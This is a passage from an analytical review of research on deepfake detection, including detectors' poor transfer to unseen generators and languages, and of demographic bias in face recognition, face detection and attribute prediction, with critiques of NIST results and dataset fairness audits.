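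Language may be part of the reason, but the recordings also differ from the training data in that they come from the web and are of much poorer quality. Set D's Fréchet audio distance (lower is better) averages 40, compared with about 6 for the other two sets. English recordings from the same sources would have helped to separate the effects of language and quality, but Thakral and colleagues don't break the results down by language.

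Set D also has 225 video clips with sound. None of the three methods that combine sound and picture correctly classified more than 20% of any type of fake.

### Balance without a comparison

Face recognition systems are known to make more errors on some demographic groups than on others. Deepfake detectors could have the same problem, and ILLUSION's design makes it possible to check. Thakral and colleagues sorted people into eight groups by sex and four bands of skin tone, based on the Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. They chose 25 people for each group and swapped faces only within groups. The 8,200 synthetic faces in Set B are also divided evenly, with 1,025 per group.

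But neither the paper nor its appendix reports results by sex or skin tone. The claim that the dataset promotes fairness is therefore based on who appears in it, and the published figures don't show whether the detectors miss more fakes of dark-skinned women than of light-skinned men.

Set A would also be a weak basis for that comparison. Its test portion has only five people per group, so one or two unusual faces could shift a group's score. The researchers also had too few English-language videos of women in the medium-dark band, so they collected videos from YouTube and swapped in computer-generated faces. For the other groups, they swapped in the faces of real people. A detector might do better or worse on the medium-dark women because their fakes were made from different source material.

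### Naming the generator

Investigators may want to know which program made a fake as well as whether it is one. On ILLUSION, DSP-FWA identified the right face-swapping program 98.7% of the time, the right image generator 91.1% and the right video generator 99.8%. The audio detectors were right at least 94% of the time. Thakral and colleagues infer that every generator leaves a distinct signature, which could help trace deepfakes to their source.

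The detectors in these tests had seen every generator in training, and the test fakes came from the same production process as the training fakes. In *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?*, Baxavanakis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2025) trained five networks to identify the method used to make a fake, then tested them on fakes that other researchers had made with the same methods. Average accuracy was about 98% on the dataset used for training and between 21% and 24% on other datasets. The networks had evidently learned a good deal about each dataset's video quality, compression or lighting along with the signature of each method.

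Results varied widely around the average. Networks trained to recognize a method called FaceSwap on one dataset recognized almost none of the FaceSwap fakes in another, and often none at all. A score of zero is odd, and may mean that the two datasets use the name for different software. At the other extreme, networks trained on DF-Platter recognized at least 98% of the fakes that another team had made with FSGAN, and 63% to 69% of those in a third dataset. Networks trained on the other team's fakes, however, recognized only 13% to 39% of DF-Platter's.

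Baxavanakis and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the training data, though size may also have contributed, since DF-Platter is several times larger than the dataset it outperformed. The result is better evidence than anything in the ILLUSION paper that the group's data can improve a detector.

*DeepfakeGenome* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller drop after training networks to tell 36 generators apart. The best network identified the right generator for 92% of fakes from the same source material and 84% of fakes whose source material came from another dataset. The larger number of generators may have forced the networks to learn real signatures. Or the fakes in both datasets may have come from the same software with the same settings, which would make this an easier test than the one by Baxavanakis and colleagues.

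A forger can also use several generators in a row, each working on the output of the last. Vatsa's group calls this chain a phylogeny, after the family trees of biology. The group's DeePhy dataset (2022) has 5,040 fakes made with one, two or three successive face swaps. The best of six detectors reached 88.89% accuracy on DeePhy, according to the survey *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023), and all six did much better on real videos than on fakes.

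The successor, DeePhyV2, has longer chains and 8,960 fakes from four generators, including diffusion models. In *DeePhyNet*, Thakral, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a network that decides whether a video is fake, names the generators and puts them in order. They report that it had the best overall results across the three tasks.

Independent work suggests that long chains are very hard to reconstruct. In *SEED*, Hoi, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made one to four edits to pictures of faces, such as recolouring the hair and then adding a hat. The best methods recovered the exact sequence of edits for 93% of pictures with one edit, 77% with two, 50% with three and under 25% with four. Later edits can cover the traces of earlier ones. The task in SEED is to identify which features changed, while DeePhyNet identifies the generators, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the difficulty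 of DeePhyNet's task.

### IndicFake and voices in Indian languages

In *IndicFake Meets SAFARI-LLM*, Ranjan, Vatsa and Singh (2025) built a dataset of more than 4.2 million audio samples, or 7,350 hours, in English and 17 Indian languages. (The project page refers to 18 Indian languages, apparently by counting English.) The languages belong to three families, Indo-European, Dravidian and Sino-Tibetan, so researchers can test whether a detector trained on one family works on another.

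Their detector, SAFARI-LLM, uses Whisper, a speech recognition model, to capture what the speaker says and m-HuBERT, a multilingual speech model, to capture how the speech sounds. Another module merges the two and passes the result to a language model, LLaMA-7B, which the researchers adapted to the task. Using both the words and the sound is meant to make the detector depend less on patterns specific to one language.

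Ranjan and colleagues report that SAFARI-LLM beat 14 other detectors. After training on English, it was 94.21% accurate on Japanese and 84.48% accurate on Chinese. These results are far better than those of ILLUSION's audio detectors on Set D, but they come from different recordings in two older datasets, WaveFake and DECRO, so they don't show that SAFARI-LLM would have succeeded on Set D. They also don't measure transfer from English to Hindi or Tamil, which matters most in India. According to the ILLUSION paper's count, WaveFake contains only fakes, so accuracy on it depends on which real recordings the testers add.

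Another Indian team has since studied a newer kind of fake. In *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) worked with speech in 12 Indian languages that had passed through neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound and rebuild it. Many recent voice generators use such codecs. The team's detector reached 98.32% accuracy, apparently on the same dataset, but detectors with similarly high scores have often done worse on new data.

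### Unseen fakes in 2026

In the most thorough recent test on faces, Wang and colleagues trained 15 detectors on the same four older face-manipulation methods and tested them on 59 others, including the commercial generators GPT-4o and Nano Banana. The best detector, LSDA, had an average AUC of 0.729. F3Net, one of the detectors in the ILLUSION tests, scored 0.693, ahead of the newer Effort at 0.675. This weakens the objection that ILLUSION's visual detectors were too old to be informative, at least when old and new detectors are trained on the same data.

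Effort had an AUC of 0.957 on pictures from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. Its AUC was 0.619 on diffusion models and 0.441, worse than guessing, on closed commercial generators. LSDA scored 0.815 on the commercial generators. It mixes the internal features of different kinds of fake during training, so the network also trains on combinations that no single generator produced.

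These results partly reflect the training data. All four training methods come from FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection, and Wang and colleagues say that such a narrow set may no longer be suitable for judging detectors. A company that updates its training data every month should do better. But the researchers started collecting their fakes in 2025 and left out the newest generators, which may be harder to detect.

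More varied training data seems to help, but detectors are still less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on. When Baxavanakis and colleagues trained detectors on ForgeryNet, a larger collection with eight manipulation methods, accuracy was around 90% on ForgeryNet and between 67% and 76% on other datasets.

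## Comparisons across demographic groups and audits of datasets

Face recognition networks can do badly on unfamiliar people, much as deepfake detectors do badly on unfamiliar fakes. In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (2019), Nagpal, Singh, Vatsa and colleagues tested this for race and age. Psychologists have long known that people recognize faces of their own race more easily than faces of other races, which is called the own-race effect. The team wanted to know whether networks do something similar.

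### Own-race and own-age effects

The researchers trained a small network, LightCNN-9, from scratch on either white or Black faces and tested it on both. The white faces came from Multi-PIE (over 44,000 pictures of 336 people) and the Black faces from MORPH (over 52,000 pictures of 10,409 people). They used 70% of the people for training and the rest for testing.

| GAR (%) at a FAR of 1% | Tested on white faces | Tested on Black faces |
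|---|---|---|
| Trained on white faces | 79.2 | 34.3 |
| Trained on Black faces | 28.9 | 84.3 |

These gaps are huge, but each race comes from a single database, so testing a network on a new race also means testing it on new cameras and lighting. As a check, the researchers tested both networks on RFW, a set of web photographs of several races. On the white faces in RFW, the network trained on Black faces did about 22% worse than the other one, compared with 64% worse in the main test. They conclude that race caused the drop, not the change of database. The smaller gap suggests that the database accounts for much of the original gap, although harder pictures can also narrow a gap. They report a similar trend across RFW but give no figure for its Black faces, which would show whether training on Multi-PIE produces a better network for web photographs in general.

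Three larger networks, which other developers had trained on 10 million pictures or more, provide stronger evidence:

| GAR (%) at a FAR of 1% | White, Multi-PIE | Black, MORPH | White, RFW | Black, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 90.6 | 77.3 |
| SENet50 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 90.4 | 76.4 |
| LightCNN-29 | 96.5 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 58.2 |

Both groups in RFW come from the same kind of source, and all three networks did much worse on Black faces. ResNet50 failed to match 9% of the genuine pairs of white faces and 23% of the genuine pairs of Black faces. Nagpal and colleagues plausibly blame the training data, but they don't report its racial composition.

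The age experiments are less conclusive. The researchers trained one LightCNN-9 on each of three age groups (0–14, 15–32, and 33 or over) but tested each network only on its own group. They therefore couldn't show an own-age effect, which would require, for example, that a network trained on children recognize children better than a network trained on adults does. The large networks, ResNet50 and SENet50, were poor at recognizing children, with GARs below 45%, compared with 81% to 83% for people aged 15 to 32 and 76% to 78% for older people. Children may have been scarce in the training data, or their faces may be harder for any network to tell apart.

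### How far the human comparison holds

Nagpal and colleagues also mapped which parts of the face most affected each network's decisions. The network trained on white faces relied mainly on the eyes, while the one trained on Black faces relied mainly on the nose, lips, cheekbones and chin. They compare this with a 1975 study of how people describe faces, in which white participants mentioned traits such as eye and hair colour. The researchers conclude that networks behave much like humans.

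The match with the 1975 finding is loose. In one passage, the paper says Black participants attended to the mouth, lips and nose, and in another, to the eyes and lips. A second type of map also shows a different pattern, in which the network trained on white faces uses more of the whole face and its outline, while the other focuses on the lips and the area above the eyes. The researchers judged the resemblance by eye from sample maps. Differences in lighting between the two databases could also have led the networks to focus on different regions.

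The comparison between networks and people works better if it is about exposure. Psychologists often attribute the own-race effect to limited contact with other races, and practice can reduce it. The small networks also did badly on a race they hadn't seen. But a network has no race of its own, and all three large networks did better on white faces after training on varied data.

Balancing the training data may not be enough to remove bias. Singh, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis*, cite an experiment in which training on one racial group gave less biased results than training on a balanced set. Nagpal and colleagues suggest borrowing psychologists' methods for reducing the effect in humans, but don't test any.

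### Later systems in NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests more recent systems, using algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, it found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. The gaps can still be very large, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide updated in December 2025. The guide covers searches of photographs against a gallery of about 350,000 people born in four regions.

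In one example, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the gallery returned a wrong person about 200 times as often as such searches for Eastern European women. For West African women, the figure was about 19 times. The gallery contains over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gives the software more chances to make a mistake. But it contains less than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the size of the group can't explain its higher error rate.

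The 2019 study by Vatsa's group, which was not designed to find gaps of this kind, reports the GAR at a FAR of 1%, apparently with a separate threshold for each test set. NIST applies one threshold to everyone, as most real systems do, so a group whose members the software scores as more similar to one another gets more false matches. NIST's one-to-one tests also use a much stricter overall false match rate of 0.003%.

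NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on those tests, gives different causes for the two kinds of error. Missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph and can occur, for instance, when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches vary between groups even in good photographs, possibly because the training data included too few people from some groups. Nagpal and colleagues also emphasize training data, but NIST can't test this explanation directly because it doesn't control what developers train on.

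### Finding a face, guessing an attribute, recognizing a person

Researchers look for bias in face recognition, in the earlier step of face detection, which finds the face in a picture, and in software that guesses attributes such as sex, age or whether the person is smiling. In their 2021 survey, Singh and colleagues name all three tasks but discuss detection and recognition under one heading. The best-known study they cite, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women most often. Because the study tested guesses about sex, it doesn't show that face recognition would confuse two darker-skinned women with each other.

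The disadvantaged group can change with the task. According to the survey, face verification produces more false matches and more missed matches for women than for men. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* by Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), another paper from Vatsa's group, found that face detection performed worse on men.

The researchers collected 1,200 pictures from the web and tested four face detectors on 200 of them, which show 288 faces. They counted a face as found if the overlap between the detector's box and a hand-drawn box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

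| Faces found (%) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 85.5 | 72.8 |
| BlazeFace | 70.9 | 62.1 |
| DSFD | 99.1 | 93.5 |
| RetinaFace | 90.6 | 85.8 |

The percentages imply 117 women's faces and 169 men's, so chance could easily account for RetinaFace's gap. A bigger problem is that the annotators drew loose boxes around faces while the software drew tight ones, a mismatch that matters most for small faces. When Mittal and colleagues looked at the pictures, they saw that DSFD and RetinaFace had located the faces well, and they think the mismatch badly affected the result for men. They also found that side views and dim light made faces harder to detect, and they warn against attributing such effects to sex.

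At a stricter overlap threshold of 0.6, retraining MTCNN on the group's pictures raised its average by over 20 points but widened the gap between women and men from 14.7 to 17.4 points. Balancing the training set by sex didn't help much, as the gap was still 16.8 points.

The direction of the result has some independent support. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, tested how well face detectors work on noisy images. Academic detectors did worse on older people and on people who present as masculine, and commercial detectors were at least as biased.

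### Reducing bias without knowing sex or age

Vatsa's group has worked on reducing bias mainly in attribute prediction. One of its methods, from 2020, uses an adversarial perturbation to make an existing model treat groups more evenly. Reducing bias with a technique also used in attacks doesn't prove the argument of Singh and colleagues that attacks and bias are one problem.

Most methods require the sex, race or age of the people in the training pictures, which privacy rules may forbid collecting. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to do without this information in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*. For a task such as deciding whether someone is wearing a necktie, they first train an ordinary model and check its accuracy across other labelled attributes, such as hair colour or nose size. They pick the attribute with the largest difference in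 accuracy, hoping that it is correlated with sex or age. They can add a second attribute if it is statistically independent of the first.

Combining the necktie label with one such attribute gives four classes, and with two attributes it gives eight. The researchers then train the network to keep the classes apart by minimizing

loss = Σ VₚV_q ÷ ‖Mₚ − M_q‖²

Here M is the average of a class's responses in the network, V is their spread, and the sum runs over pairs of different classes p and q. The loss is small when every class is compact and far from the others. A second term discourages the network from learning the same feature twice. Finally, they train a classifier on top to answer the original question.

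They tested the method on two labelled face datasets, LFWA (13,233 images) and CelebA (202,599), and used the sex and age labels only for scoring. In the results below, which are for one extra attribute, the first three rows come from LFWA and the rest from CelebA.

| Attribute | Overall accuracy (%) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap by age (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose | 77.4 → 82.8 | 2.7 → 1.1 | 10.8 → 5.2 |
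| Black hair | 87.6 → 91.0 | 5.3 → 3.4 | 12.3 → 9.4 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 72.6 → 75.7 | 27.1 → 23.1 | 12.9 → 11.6 |
| Necktie | 93.0 → 96.3 | 18.0 → 9.2 | 15.9 → 6.5 |
| Sideburns | 95.4 → 97.6 | 12.0 → 6.2 | 3.6 → 1.7 |
| Grey hair | 96.8 → 98.0 | 5.9 → 3.4 | 12.5 → 7.6 |

Every gap narrowed, and overall accuracy rose. According to the 2021 survey, reducing bias can make a model less accurate on well-represented groups, but here no group lost more than 0.04 points. The results were close to those of a version given people's sex or age during training.

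But the ordinary model was a weak baseline. Majumdar and colleagues say it predicted that nobody in LFWA had a fringe. It probably also gave a blanket "no" for the three CelebA attributes, because a rival method's scores match its own exactly in every group. A model that never detects a necktie is wrong about everyone who wears one, so its 18-point gap would only reflect how many more men than women wear them. Any model that learned to detect neckties would probably have narrowed the gap.

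Adversarially reweighted learning is a more informative comparison because it also needs no sex or age labels. Averaged over the LFWA attributes, the new method had an accuracy of 84.5% and a gap between the sexes of 7.4 points, compared with 80.3% and 9.4 points for adversarially reweighted learning.

The researchers also propose a new measure of bias, but its formula reduces to the difference in overall error rates between two groups. That difference can be tiny even when the types of error differ between the groups. For fringes, the version with two extra attributes had a gap of 0.08 points between men and women, yet it missed 33% of the men who had a fringe and 20% of the women who had one.

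For sideburns, the attribute the method chose had a correlation of 0.79 with sex, where 1 would be perfect. The network was therefore learning a close proxy for sex, which might not satisfy a law against using a person's sex.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps are also shrinking in age estimation, another attribute task. Neither result measures whether face recognition has become fairer.

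### Scoring the datasets

Since researchers so often blame training data, Vatsa's group has also tried to grade it. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023), in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, scored 52 face datasets and eight collections of chest X-rays. The fairness score is

F = Σ (r × v) + l

The sum covers sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. For each, r is the number of groups in the dataset divided by the number on a fixed list: three for sex (including "other"), six for skin tone, nine for ethnicity and ten for age. Evenness is v = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln k, where p is each group's share and k is the number of groups present. It equals 1 when all the groups are the same size. The label score l is 1 if people described themselves, 0.67 if a classifier assigned the labels and 0.33 if an annotator judged by appearance. The maximum total is 5.

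The formula penalizes imbalance only lightly. For a dataset with three men to every woman, r is 2/3 and v is 0.81, so sex contributes 0.54 points, compared with 0.67 if the numbers were equal.

The privacy score starts at 6 and drops by one for each kind of revealing label: names, sensitive attributes, accessories, objects such as credit cards, locations and medical conditions. For legal compliance, a dataset gets one point each for approval by an ethics board, consent from the people shown, and a way for them to have their data corrected or removed.

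The overall score averages the three after dividing each by its maximum. Casual Conversations, a Meta dataset, scored 1.56 for fairness, 5 for privacy and 3 for compliance:

(1.56 ÷ 5 + 5 ÷ 6 + 3 ÷ 3) ÷ 3 = 0.71

This was the highest score among the face datasets. Three of the paper's authors work at Meta, but readers can check the arithmetic using the published formula.

Fairness scores averaged 0.96 out of 5, and the highest was 2.71, for UTKFace. Compliance averaged 0.58 out of 3, and 89% of the datasets scored 0 or 1. Mittal and colleagues assumed there was no approval or consent process if the dataset's paper or website didn't mention one, so some of the low scores may reflect poor documentation. They acknowledge that a lack of consent doesn't always break the law.

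They point out a conflict between fairness and privacy, since the labels needed to measure fairness also reveal sensitive information. This leads to some odd rankings. Caltech 10K Web Faces has no demographic labels, so it scored 0 for fairness, 0 for compliance and the maximum of 6 for privacy. Its average of 0.33 is higher than the 0.30 of CelebA, which has labels. But the photographs in Caltech 10K Web Faces came from the web, and a photograph of someone's face can identify them without any label.

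The scoring of labels is also debatable. Mittal and colleagues rate classifiers above human annotators for their consistency, but a classifier can repeatedly make the same mistake about one group. At least one published score also looks wrong. BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers from several races, which should give it at least 0.55 for fairness, but the table lists 0.33, the value for appearance-based labels alone.

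The fairness score doesn't account for image quality or for combinations such as older dark-skinned women. The researchers note that it also doesn't account for duplicate images, and that a group that is harder to recognize may need more than an equal share of the data. They don't test whether networks trained on higher-scoring datasets have more equal error rates across groups, so the score describes a dataset's contents but can't yet be used to predict how a system trained on it will behave.

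### Groups within India

"Indian" is one of the audit's nine ethnic groups. NIST combines India with Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Afghanistan and Myanmar under "South Asia" and says it lacks finer data on ethnicity. It compares false matches in one-to-one tests for South Asia and Eastern Europe, but a regional average could hide large differences, for example, between people from Kerala and people from Nagaland.

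Singh and colleagues raised this problem in their 2021 survey, writing that Indian faces vary greatly in skin tone and appearance and that no existing database gave the distribution of such subgroups within an ethnicity. The Indian Institute of Science's face dataset, which the 2023 audit included, is a partial exception. Its roughly 1,600 pictures are labeled as north or south Indian, but its creators used them to study how well people and machines guess a person's region, an attribute task.

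None of the studies or tests described here reports face recognition error rates by region or skin tone within India, where Aadhaar and DigiYatra use face data. The group's DF-Platter dataset has Indian faces and its ILLUSION dataset balances sex and skin tone, but both test deepfake detectors, not face recognition.

A first measurement wouldn't need a very large dataset. At NIST's setting of 0.003%, a million pairs of different people would produce about 30 false matches, and about 1,400 people of the same sex and similar age would form that many pairs. Researchers would need about 1,400 such people from each region or skin-tone group, with at least two photographs of each person to measure missed matches as well.
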